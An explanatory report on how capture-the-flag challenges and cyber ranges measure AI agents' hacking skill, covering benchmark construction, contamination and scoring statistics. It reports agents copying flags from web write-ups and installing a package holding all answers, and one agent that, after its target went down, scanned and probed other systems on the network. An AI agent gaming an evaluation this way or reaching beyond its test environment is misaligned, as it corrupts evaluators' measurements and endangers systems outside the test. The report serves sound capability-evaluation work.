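# Capture-the-flag and cyber-range evaluations of AI agents

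## What these evaluations measure

Capture-the-flag and cyber-range evaluations test how well an AI system can break into computers. An evaluator sets up a target, gives the system a goal inside it, and has a program check whether the system reached it. Security teams need these skills to find and repair weaknesses, and attackers need them to get in. Developers and governments therefore want to know how skilled a new model is, preferably before the public can use it.

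Capture-the-flag (CTF) evaluations take their format from competitions in which teams of people earn points by solving hacking puzzles. Each puzzle, called a CTF challenge, is a self-contained task with a secret string of text, the flag, hidden behind a weakness, or vulnerability. To get the flag, the player has to find the vulnerability and use it, which is called exploiting it. A typical flag looks like flag{some-words-here}, a format that rarely appears by accident.

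Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, took 40 challenges from four competitions and sorted them into the usual categories:

- In a web challenge the target is a website or web service, and the player looks for a flaw such as a login check that fails to keep strangers out.
- In a cryptography challenge the player gets scrambled data and has to recover the original, often because the author chose a weak or home-made cipher.
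- In a reverse engineering challenge the player gets a finished program without its source code and has to work out what it does.
- In an exploitation challenge ("pwn" in contest slang) the player finds a mistake in a compiled program and uses it to take control of the program while it runs.
- In a forensics challenge the player searches files, logs or recorded network traffic for information that someone has hidden or deleted.

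A sixth category, miscellaneous, covers challenges that don't fit the others. *HackSynth* (2024) and *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (2024) describe the categories similarly. The categories require quite different skills. For example, *NYU CTF Bench* (2024), another collection of contest challenges, lists low-level programming and debuggers under exploitation, but packet analysis and web development under web. A single overall score averages performance across these skills, so it changes with the mix of challenges.

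### The agent and its scaffold

A language model on its own takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or contact a server. To do that it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that provides its instructions, tools, memory handling, planning and stopping rules. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes scaffolds as external structures that let a model, for example, use tools or split a task into parts. An agent is a model that works in a loop inside a scaffold, choosing actions, running them with tools and reading the results.

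Each round of the loop in Cybench has three steps. First, the model reads its memory, which at the start holds only the prompt, and writes a response containing an action, usually a command for a Linux computer. The framework then runs the command in the practice environment and returns the output, which Zhang and colleagues call an observation. Finally, the scaffold adds the response and the observation to the memory. The loop stops when the agent submits an answer or reaches the maximum number of rounds. The Cybench agent's memory was limited by design to the original prompt and the last three responses and observations.

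Models process text in tokens, which may be whole words or a few characters. Each round uses tokens because the model rereads its memory and writes a new response. Evaluators therefore set a token budget, which limits how much text a model can read and write in one run. These budgets have become large. In its spring 2026 tests, AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for its easier challenges and 100 million for a simulated network.

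### One challenge from prompt to flag

In an invented challenge, an evaluator writes a short note from a lighthouse keeper that ends with the flag, flag{keep-the-lamp-lit}. She shifts every letter three places forward in the alphabet and saves the result as note.txt, whose last line is iodj{nhhs-wkh-odps-olw}.

She places the file on the practice computer and gives the agent a prompt, which might read: "The file note.txt contains a message from a lighthouse keeper. Recover the message and submit the flag, which has the form flag{...}." The scaffold adds a description of two tools, one for running commands and one for submitting an answer.

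In the first round the agent opens the file, and the observation is a page of gibberish. The curly brackets are intact, and the prompt gave the form of the flag. In the second round the model proposes that "iodj" stands for "flag", which would mean a shift of three letters, and it writes a few lines of code to shift the whole note back. The output is readable English, and in the third round the agent submits flag{keep-the-lamp-lit}.

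The scorer checks only whether the submitted flag matches the stored answer, and records a 1 if it does. An agent can therefore score 0 after working out the cipher if it drops a hyphen when copying the flag, or score 1 because it found the flag in a file the evaluator forgot to delete. Someone has to read the full record of the run to detect either case. Cybench's scorer works almost the same way, but it also awards the point if the flag appears in a command's output, and it logs tokens and time.

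### The stages of an intrusion

Solving the lighthouse challenge takes one idea. Most CTF challenges are harder, but Zhang and colleagues note that each one typically demonstrates a single skill, while real attacks may chain several vulnerabilities together. Security specialists divide such an attack into stages. The names vary between schemes, but five stages are enough for this report.

- Reconnaissance: the intruder finds out which machines, services and accounts exist and how they connect.
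- First access: the intruder gets a foothold, such as the ability to log in to one machine as an ordinary user.
- Gaining privileges: the intruder turns that limited access into the rights of an administrator.
- Moving between machines: the intruder uses what the first machine gives away, such as stored passwords, to enter others.
- Reaching the goal: the intruder does what the attack was for, for example copying protected files or taking control of the whole network.

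The stages overlap in practice, and attackers repeat reconnaissance on every new machine. To test the stages together, evaluators use a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines for practising or testing attacks and defence. A long-horizon scenario is an intrusion task that needs many dependent steps, usually across several machines. For instance, AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

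A range need not cover every stage of an attack. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's own work, Ghanem (2025) said that its ranges at that time assumed the intruder already had initial access. A report that an agent "took over a network" is hard to interpret without knowing the agent's starting position, meaning the access and credentials it held when the run began.

### From questions to ranges

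*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces automated hacking to the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which programs had to find and exploit vulnerabilities on their own. It places the turn to tool-using language models after 2020. Ghanem recalled that in 2023 many evaluations of these models' hacking skill were still graded questions and answers. An evaluator puts hundreds of questions to a model and scores the replies automatically, which is quick and cheap. But a correct answer about a type of vulnerability shows only that the model knows about it, not whether it could find one in an unfamiliar system and exploit it.

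CTF challenges closed much of that gap and kept the automatic grading, which mattered to AISI because it often had only a short time with a new model before release. AISI commissioned its own challenges before it adapted public ones, partly because it believed it knew better than contest organisers which risks it wanted to model, and partly because contestants publish their solutions, which a model may have read in training. AISI (2024) therefore reported results on ten private, expert-written challenges that could not have been in the training data. Public challenges still had one advantage, since hundreds of people had already tried them and their times provided a human baseline without further testing.

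In February 2025, Ghanem argued against relying on CTF challenges alone, mostly because he found them unrealistic. Many test skills only on Linux, while company networks also run Windows. The target is at most a few containers (sealed-off environments that behave like small separate computers) on a flat network where each can connect to all the others, so an agent has little to explore and few false trails to follow. Hardly any challenges include monitoring that might catch an intruder. The test ends when the agent finds a string, although a real attacker would want to use the access. He conceded that evaluators could fix each of these faults within a CTF challenge, but AISI judged it better to build whole networks from scratch.

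A test can no longer rank strong models once they all score close to the maximum, and rising scores have brought some evaluations nearer to that point. In 2024, the best models in Cybench solved, without hints, only challenges that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, no model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, reports that OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 short "Atomic" challenges at least once and averaged 100% in two of the three skill areas. It averaged 52% in the third, evading detection, so the suite still left room to measure improvement there.

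The early ranges now have a similar problem. AISI wrote in April 2026 that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that it expected environments without defences to soon stop separating the most capable models. By December, two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a range that was configured to resist attack and had no deliberately planted route to the goal. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite moves further from simulation by setting verifiable goals on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities.

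Older forms of evaluation are still in use. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, from May 2026, describes a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty that AISI runs alongside its ranges. Short tasks are easier to repeat, and they help evaluators identify which skill an agent lacks when it gets stuck in a long scenario.

### Who runs the tests and what follows from them

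AISI was founded in 2023 and had studied more than 30 AI systems by the end of 2025. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, from August 2026, explains that AISI gets access to models before release but does not approve or ban them. It passes its findings to the developers, who can then strengthen their safeguards. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI lists a July 2026 joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. In late 2024, AISI and CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

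Developers also test their own models and hire outside firms. Irregular ran its three suites on GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Anthropic has entered its Claude models in hacking competitions against people, and says one advantage is that the challenges are new to everyone, so the model cannot have seen the answers. Academic groups mostly build benchmarks that anyone can rerun. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) uses four of these, with 240 challenges in all. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) cites CVE-Bench as a move from contest puzzles towards vulnerabilities in real web applications. Open benchmarks let outsiders check results, but their solutions may leak, a risk that led AISI to write private challenges.

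Developers use the results most formally to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of skill at which the company has committed to stronger precautions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that preliminary evaluations could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" cyber level, which concerns attacks on hardened targets without human help. The company said it had scaled up the testing of its safeguards and security controls in response. The following month, it described how it had combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments in preparing the model's release.

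Results can also shape the terms of a release, and people then disagree about what the results justify. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough that the company launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics answered that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with it on a range of cyber benchmarks. Similar scores do not determine how a developer should respond to them, and in the UK that decision stays with the developer.

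After the April tests, AISI recommended basics such as regular security updates, access controls and logging. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the Zero Energy result prompted the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to tell organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The NCSC's measures, listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, include cutting off internet access for services that do not need it, dealing with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged that none of this advice was new but said organisations now needed to act on it more urgently, even though the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened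 organisation.

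## How a capture-the-flag challenge is built

The lighthouse challenge needed only a file, a prompt and a stored answer. Most challenges have more parts, and a mistake in any of them can change the score even though the agent's skill stays the same. Zhang and colleagues explain the parts using MOTP, a contest challenge. Its target is a web server with a login page that asks for one-time passwords, which the agent has to get past to reach the flag.

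### The target, the weakness and the flag

The target is the system the agent attacks. In Cybench it can include local files, which the agent can open and run directly, and files on a separate server, which the agent can reach only over the network. In MOTP the agent gets a local copy of the server's code to study as well as the running server to attack. The two are identical except that the local copy contains a dummy flag, so an agent cannot score 1 just by reading the files. If the server crashed, every agent would score 0, so Cybench has an automated probe to confirm that each server is running and reachable.

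The weakness is the flaw the author wants the agent to find. MOTP has two such flaws. Its files expose the login details, and its server checks the one-time passwords incorrectly. If an author accidentally leaves an easier way in, the challenge measures a different skill from the one it is labeled as testing.

Some weaknesses are too simple to measure much. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) found three such challenges in InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks from a contest for high school students. To get the flag, an agent only had to run a file supplied with the task and sometimes enter a password. Nearly all the models they tested solved every version of these challenges. Such challenges raise every model's score and make the differences between models look smaller.

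The flag has to be unique and hard to guess, and the scorer has to accept it when it is submitted. Anthropic found that its grading of Cybench had marked some correct submissions as wrong, and warned that its corrected figures might not match its previously published ones.

### The prompt, the agent's machine and the network

The prompt states the goal and lists the files and servers available to the agent. In *NYU CTF Bench*, each challenge has a single file containing its details. The model is given the name, the description, the list of starting files and the server's address, but not the flag. If the evaluator leaves out the address, the agent has to search for something the human contestants knew from the start. If the description includes too much, the agent can skip part of the work.

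Evaluators sometimes give agents hints. Cybench breaks each challenge into subtasks, a series of questions that lead to the flag. In the MOTP challenge, the first question asks which file contains the login details and the last asks for the flag. With a single attempt at each of the 40 challenges, GPT-4o solved 12.5% without subtasks and 17.5% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 17.5% to 15.0%, a difference of one challenge. Scores with hints are not comparable to scores without them.

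The wording can also affect whether a model refuses to take part. After some early refusals, Zhang and colleagues added a sentence describing the agent as a security expert assessing a system for vulnerabilities. Only two of their eight models still sometimes refused. A refusal scores 0, like a failed attempt, although it gives no information about skill.

The agent also needs its own machine to work from. Evaluators often choose Kali Linux, which comes with many security tools. If a tool the solution depends on is missing, or the connection between the model and the machine is unreliable, the agent can fail for reasons unrelated to hacking. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) recorded 3,024 attempts at challenges from NYU CTF Bench. Only 158 succeeded, and 870 ended because something on the machine hung, typically a text editor that never returned control or a script that never finished.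 One of the two agents tested had this problem much more often than the other, so part of the fault lay with the agent software.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* describes a way to avoid such stalls. The agent states how long to wait, and when the time is up it gets whatever output has appeared. After each run, the researchers restore both the agent's machine and the target to a clean state, because an agent might otherwise find files or passwords left over from an earlier attempt.

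Finally, the evaluator must decide what the agent can reach over the network. Rules that are too strict may block something the intended solution needs, while loose rules may let the agent attack systems outside the test or look up the answer. The same researchers connect the agent to its target over a private network and let it search the web, but remove known solutions and direct references to the flag from the results.

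### Checking that the intended solution works

An agent's failure on a challenge is informative only if the challenge is solvable. The challenge's author therefore provides a reference solution, a known way to get from the starting files to the flag. It is most useful as a program, because the evaluator can rerun it whenever something changes. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every Cybench task and had their system rerun the scripts automatically, because many contest challenges no longer build or work outside the contest.

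NYU CTF Bench contains 200 challenges from 2017 to 2023, taken from CSAW, a yearly contest run by New York University. Its developers started with 568 challenges, checked them by hand, and kept the ones they could validate. Older challenges often depended on outdated software, so the developers packaged each one with the versions it needed.

Even so, Lee and colleagues later listed 26 of 210 challenges in the benchmark as needing modification:

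- Nine lacked the files needed to start the target.
- Seven referred to internal network addresses or to web pages that were no longer available.
- Five lacked other essential files, and the researchers could not repair any of them.
- Five contained oddities such as fake flags, which the researchers left alone because the original author seemed to have intended them.

If an evaluator keeps the five irreparable challenges in a set of 210, a perfect agent can score at most 97.6%. This limit matters little when the best agents score 20%, but when they score 95%, faulty challenges may account for a large share of their remaining failures.

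Reference solutions can also be wrong. Honarvar and colleagues had to leave out some InterCode-CTF challenges because one solution had a bug and others did not exist as programs. Even a working solution proves only that the intended route exists, and an agent may still find an easier one.

### Archives, private tasks and whole machines

Most public benchmarks take their challenges from competition archives. The material is free, experts wrote it, and contestants have already found many of its faults. Cybench's 40 challenges come from contests held between 2022 and 2024, and the fastest human team on each took from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. NYU CTF Bench is larger but draws on a single university-level contest. The people who wrote its challenges rated their difficulty from 1 to 500 points. The drawback of any archive is that contestants publish their solutions, often as step-by-step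 explanations called write-ups.

Privately written tasks, such as AISI's suite with its four tiers of difficulty, avoid this problem. But experts have to write each one from scratch, and there are no contestants to find its faults. Other people also cannot rerun the tests, as Zhang and colleagues point out about both AISI's and OpenAI's task sets. Readers therefore have to trust the evaluator that the tasks are sound.

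A third source is the virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Hobbyist websites offer many of these for download as practice targets. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* uses ten from one of these sites, HackMyVM. It uses virtual machines rather than containers because containers share the core of the host's operating system, which makes them less realistic and easier to break out of. A virtual machine can also support a challenge with several stages, such as getting in through a website and then gaining administrator rights.

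However, the researchers accepted only machines with a public write-up, because they used the write-ups to define intermediate results for scoring. They could filter write-ups out of the agent's search results, but not out of a model's training data. In preliminary testing, no agent obtained the final flag on any of the ten machines, so even if the models had seen the write-ups in training, that was not enough for them to complete a machine.

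### How far current models have saturated the benchmarks

In the original 2024 Cybench tests, the best score without subtasks was 17.5% on a single attempt and 20% over three. In April 2026, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 Cybench challenges, leaving out five because of limits in its infrastructure. The model solved every challenge every time. Anthropic called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the most capable models and said it was considering whether to keep reporting CTF results at all. It now gives more weight to tests on real software, such as CyberGym, where an agent must reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 out of 1 on CyberGym.

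Some recent results on Cybench are well below 100%. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* reports a test of six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with a spending limit of $3 per attempt. The median model recovered the flag in 36% of its Cybench runs. The two tests used different models, scaffolds and limits, so their results do not contradict each other. Cybench is saturated for leading models with enough resources, which can solve practically all of it, but it can still separate cheaper models or measure how well an agent works on a small budget.

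The evidence for NYU CTF Bench is older. The best combination Lee and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1 with an agent called EnIGMA, solved 19.4% of 180 challenges in up to three attempts of about $3 each. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and models have improved so much since then that we can't tell from this score whether the benchmark is difficult or saturated for the strongest models now.

### Contamination

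Contamination means that a challenge or its solution was in the model's training data. The model may then reproduce the answer from memory, or recognise the challenge and choose an approach that works. Looking up a solution during the test is a separate problem, although published write-ups are the source of both.

Tests on NYU CTF Bench gave an early sign of contamination. Zhang and colleagues recount that Claude 3 beat the median human on the 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. Contamination would explain the drop, but the 2023 finals may also have been harder, and two years are too few to tell. For Cybench, they chose recent challenges, so that nearly half were released after the training cutoffs of all but one of the models they tested. This no longer protects against contamination, because the contest organisers have published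 detailed write-ups and newer models have later cutoffs. Some of Mythos Preview's perfect score could come from memory, and it is impossible to tell how much from the score alone.

Lee and colleagues tried to measure the effect by telling an agent not to use any knowledge of the challenge from training and to rely only on its own reasoning. Across GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, or from 49 to 35 solved challenges out of 360. The researchers take this as a sign that much of the original success came from known solutions. But the drop is weak evidence, because a model cannot forget its training when told to, and it may also stop using ordinary security knowledge in response to the instruction.

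Full records of runs provide more direct evidence. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* examined 1,056 recovered flags from four benchmarks. In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in anything it had read during the run. Human reviewers concluded that the model had worked out 115 of these and remembered nine, so models rarely seem to recite a flag from memory. A remembered approach would be harder to detect, because the agent would still carry out the attack and the record would look as if it had worked out the approach itself.

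Published solutions have a much larger effect when an agent can search the web. Lee and colleagues added a search tool to an agent called D-CIPHER, and its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The records showed that the agent copied a flag in 63 cases and followed a write-up in eight. In one case it installed the benchmark's own software package, which included all the answers. The prompts told the agent to begin with a web search, and one suggested researching "techniques and solutions", so the experiment shows more about what web access makes possible than about what agents do without such prompts. The researchers defend the search tool because human contestants also look things up, and cutting off the web entirely removes a normal part of the job.

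### New challenges and disguised old ones

AISI kept its tasks private to guard against contamination. Lee and colleagues instead entered agents in live contests, before anyone had published solutions. Their system, CTFusion, connects several agents to a contest through a single team account. It keeps a separate record for each agent, so a challenge one agent has solved still looks unsolved to the others. It sends the organisers only the first correct flag for each challenge, which limits the effect on the human teams' rankings.

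The researchers used it in five contests in July and August 2025, with three models and two agents. On average, the agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. All three models did at least twice as well on the old challenges, and their ranking was the same on both sets.

Part of the gap may be due to difficulty rather than contamination. CTFtime, a website that tracks contests, gives each one a weight based on who takes part, how teams place and how users vote. The live contests had an average weight of 39.6, compared with 31.6 for the NYU contests, so the live challenges may have been harder. Lee and colleagues acknowledge they cannot separate the two causes and describe their results as indicative.

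Live contests last only a few days, so the researchers could not repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable margins of error. Solutions appear once a contest is over, so a model tested the following year will need different challenges, which makes it hard to compare scores over time.

Honarvar and colleagues built Evolve-CTF, a tool for reusing old challenges. It takes a challenge written in Python and rewrites the program so that it looks different but does the same thing. The weakness remains, and the tool confirms that the reference solution still works by running it. The original and its rewritten versions form a family of 24 challenges.

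The researchers built families from 16 challenges that good models could already solve, two from Cybench and 14 from InterCode-CTF. They tested nine models in 13 configurations, with five runs per version and a limit of 200,000 tokens per run. That gives 1,040 attempts for each kind of change.

| Change to the program | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None (original) | 98.0% |
| New names for all variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
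| Misleading or meaningless comments | 97.0% |
| Redundant conditions | 95.1% |
| Redundant functions | 94.3% |
| Redundant loops | 88.5% |
| All four additions together | 64.0% |
| New names and all four additions | 55.7% |
| Scrambling with a separate tool, alone or after other changes | 23% to 29% |

Renaming everything in the code made almost no difference to the models' performance, which suggests they did not depend on recognising familiar names. The combined additions lowered the score, but mostly because they made the work longer. The agents used about twice as many tool calls as on the originals. Across the whole experiment, 97.9% of failures came from running out of tokens and 1.1% from wrong flags, so some of these runs might have succeeded with a larger token budget.

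The bottom row mostly measures how well the agent can unscramble the program. The scrambling tool encrypts text and compresses the program, and the agent has to undo both before it can study the weakness.

Families of variants are a good test of whether a model can cope with unfamiliar code, but a weaker test for contamination. Every version has the same solution, so a model that remembers the approach from a write-up can still use it. The results also cover only fairly easy challenges in one programming language. An evaluator could build families from newly released challenges to test a model repeatedly on problems whose solutions it doesn't remember.

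### What a short challenge measures

A short challenge isolates one skill well, so results by category can show where an agent is weak. Lee and colleagues found that success on NYU CTF Bench averaged 18% in reverse engineering but under 5% in forensics. The forensics challenges often involved very large files, such as copies of whole disks, and the agents ran out of time or missed the relevant part. Results from small categories need some caution, though. Each combination of model and agent solved either none or one of the 14 forensics challenges, for a score of 0% or 7.1%.

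Short challenges are also cheap to repeat. At about $3 each, the 3,024 attempts in that study would have cost roughly $9,000 at most. Nobody has to judge how good an attempt was, because the flag either matches or it does not.

The same design leaves out parts of a real attack. The prompt reveals that there is a weakness to find, whereas someone testing a real system may search for days and find nothing. The agent does not have to choose a target or keep an attack going for long. *How good is Mythos?* quotes AISI as saying that real attacks link dozens of steps and can take human experts weeks. The agent also starts each separate challenge afresh, so a password it overlooked or an alarm it set off in one has no effect on the next.

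## How runs are scored and compared with human effort

The simplest way to score a run is to compare the submitted flag with the stored one, but this gives every failure the same score. If the lighthouse agent had opened the note, spotted the three-letter shift and then run out of tokens, it would have scored 0, the same as an agent that never opened the note.

If every model scores 0 on a set of challenges, the evaluator can't tell which came closest or whether a new model gets further than the previous one. Many evaluators therefore give partial credit, using either subtasks or checkpoints.

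Cybench's subtasks, the questions that lead an agent to the flag, also allow partial credit, because the evaluator can record the share the agent answers correctly. A program can check every answer, so scoring stays automatic. But the questions give the agent hints, and it might guess a short answer such as a file name.

A checkpoint is an intermediate result that earns credit even though no question asks for it. The agent attempts the whole challenge alone, and someone has to work out from the record of the run which checkpoints it reached, which is much harder to do reliably than comparing two strings.

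### Partial credit in DeepRed

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* describes DeepRed, a benchmark of ten virtual machines that gives partial credit because no agent had obtained a final flag in preliminary testing.

For each machine, the researchers turned a public write-up into a list of checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password, logging in for the first time and gaining administrator rights. Each checkpoint describes a result, so an agent gets credit whichever tool it used. A run's score is the share of checkpoints the agent reached.

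Four people first scored the records of 60 runs by hand to test whether the checkpoints were clear enough. The runs came from three models that each attempted the ten machines twice. Two people scored each record independently, without knowing which model had produced it. Scoring a record often took several hours at first, but less than an hour once the scorers knew the machines.

Simple agreement between two raters would be misleading here. Agents miss most checkpoints, so two people who mark nearly everything as missed will often agree by luck. The researchers therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

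kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two raters each mark 80% of checkpoints as missed. They would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so they would need to agree on about 91% of checkpoints to reach a kappa of 0.72. DeepRed's human raters averaged 0.78.

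To avoid scoring every run by hand, the researchers used two language models. The first condenses the record of a run into a step-by-step summary. The second, the judge, uses the summary to mark each checkpoint on a list as reached or missed.

The researchers tried three summarising models and four judges, and compared the results with the human scores. The best pair, with Gemini 3 Flash writing summaries and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging, reached a kappa of 0.72. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, all four judges did worse than chance, but it reached a kappa of 0.71 when judging Gemini's summaries. They conclude that a weak summary can remove or distort the evidence before the judge sees it.

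The 0.72 is probably slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best of 12 pairs using the same human scores they evaluated the pair against. But it is close to the human raters' 0.78, and the automated version takes a few minutes per record.

The main test covered ten models, five of which were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Each model had three runs of at most 60 steps on each machine.

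| Model | Average share of checkpoints reached | Reported range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 35% | 29% to 44% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 22% | 19% to 25% |
| Devstral 2512 | 21% | 16% to 27% |
| MiMo-V2 Flash | 20% | 19% to 22% |
| Palmyra X5 | 20% | 14% to 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 13% to 18% |
| Nova-2 Lite v1 | 13% | 12% to 16% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 12% | 10% to 16% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 12% | 10% to 13% |
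| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B | 5% | 3% to 10% |

Partial-credit scores clearly separate the best model from the rest and the weakest from most of the others. The four models that scored between 20% and 22% are too close to rank.

The best average, GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 35%, measures the share of checkpoints reached, not the chance of taking over a machine. Each checkpoint counts equally, and many agents reached theirs during reconnaissance and then failed the later stages. On a machine with six checkpoints, an agent that always reaches the first two and then stops scores 33%, the same as an agent that takes over the machine in one run out of three and reaches no checkpoints in the other two. The second agent would be much more useful to an attacker, so it helps to publish the share of complete successes next to the average.

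The checkpoints help show where agents get stuck. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. Some started over several times or repeated commands that had already failed. Others logged in as an ordinary user and looked for the flag without first gaining administrator rights. The average score across models was highest on the Whitedoor machine, at 24.6%, where the route in follows a common pattern. It was lowest on Fuzzz, at 10.1%, where the agent has to search widely and interpret less familiar clues.

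In one run, the researchers shut down the target, but the agent kept going, scanned the local network and began probing other systems, a failure no checkpoint would record. The researchers stopped the agent and fixed the fault.

DeepRed's results are a poor guide to what the strongest models could do. The researchers left out any model that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens, and they ran all ten models in the same scaffold, which may suit some better than others. The checkpoints depend on the write-ups, so an agent may make real progress without earning credit if a write-up skips a step or describes only one of several routes. The researchers saw no such case among the runs they scored by hand.

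### Scoring repeated runs

A language model picks its words partly at random, so an agent may solve a challenge once and fail it the next time with the same prompt. The DeepRed study limited testing to three runs per machine because of cost and time, and acknowledges that this is a small sample. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, and completed the attack in three.

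The success rate is the number of successes, c, divided by the number of runs, n. It estimates how likely a single attempt is to succeed. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on this range, a success rate of 30%.

Many attackers can try more than once. The measure called pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and evaluators estimate it with this formula:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

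C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k runs that contain only failures. With ten runs, seven of them failures, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

A more obvious calculation treats 30% as the true success rate and computes 1 − 0.7^5, which gives 83%. This method's answers are too low on average, because underestimating the success rate lowers the answer by more than an equal overestimate raises it. The formula with C(n, k) does not have this bias, although it may still be further from the truth in any particular case.

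Both calculations assume that a failed attempt does not affect the next one. An evaluator can arrange this by resetting the target. A real organisation might notice the first attempt and close the way in, in which case pass@5 would overstate the risk. Pass@5 could also understate the risk, since an attacker who remembers what went wrong may do better the second time.

The evaluator calculates pass@k for each challenge in a set and averages the results. Models with the same success rate can have different averages. Suppose one model solves half the challenges every time and never solves the others, while another solves each challenge half the time. Both have a success rate of 50%, but pass@5 is 50% for the first and 97% for the second.

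Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty about the success rate itself. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in, say, 95% of repeated experiments. The Wilson interval suits small samples. With p for the measured success rate and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

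For three successes in ten runs, this gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. Pass@5 would be about 43% at the low end of that range and 99% at the high end, so the figure of 92% is far less precise than it looks.

The Wilson interval also works when an agent never succeeds. If an agent fails all ten of its runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 28%, and if it fails all three of three runs, the rate could be as high as 56%. So evaluators need many runs to claim that a model can't do something, whereas one genuine success is enough to show that it can.

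Differences between models need the same caution. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. The Wilson interval for six in ten is 31% to 83%, which overlaps substantially with the interval for three in ten. If the two versions were equally skilled, chance alone would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The results on The Last Ones are therefore not enough to establish that the newer version is better, though it probably is, since it also completed a second range that the earlier one had failed to complete.

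Which figure to use depends on the risk the evaluator is worried about.

| Question about the risk | Figure | Value for 3 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is an attacker with only one chance to succeed? | Success rate | 30% |
| How likely is an attacker with five chances to succeed at least once? | pass@5 | about 92% |
| How high or low could the true success rate plausibly be? | 95% Wilson interval | about 11% to 60% |

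All three figures also depend on which runs the evaluator counts. The CTFusion researchers' test on NYU CTF Bench had a success rate of 5.2%, which would have been 7.3% without the attempts in which something on the agent's machine hung. Excluding those attempts is reasonable if the evaluator's own equipment was at fault, but less so if the agent caused the problem. Evaluators should report how many runs they excluded and why. For instance, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the two models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, and a reader needs to know how many runs were not completed.

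Intervals for a whole suite are more complicated, because ten runs on each of 40 challenges are not 400 independent results. A model that has solved a challenge nine times will probably solve it again, so the tenth run adds little information. AISI therefore resamples at two levels. It draws tasks at random from its suite, allowing repeats, then draws runs at random within each task and recalculates the result. After doing this 1,000 times, it takes the range that contains the middle 95% of results. If the suite has only a few tasks of some kind, the range is wide however many runs each task had.

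### Human time as a scale of difficulty

A success rate of 60% could be impressive or trivial, depending on how hard the challenges are. To compare results across different sets of challenges, evaluators need a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the models. They usually use the time a skilled person needs to solve each challenge, which they take from one of three sources.

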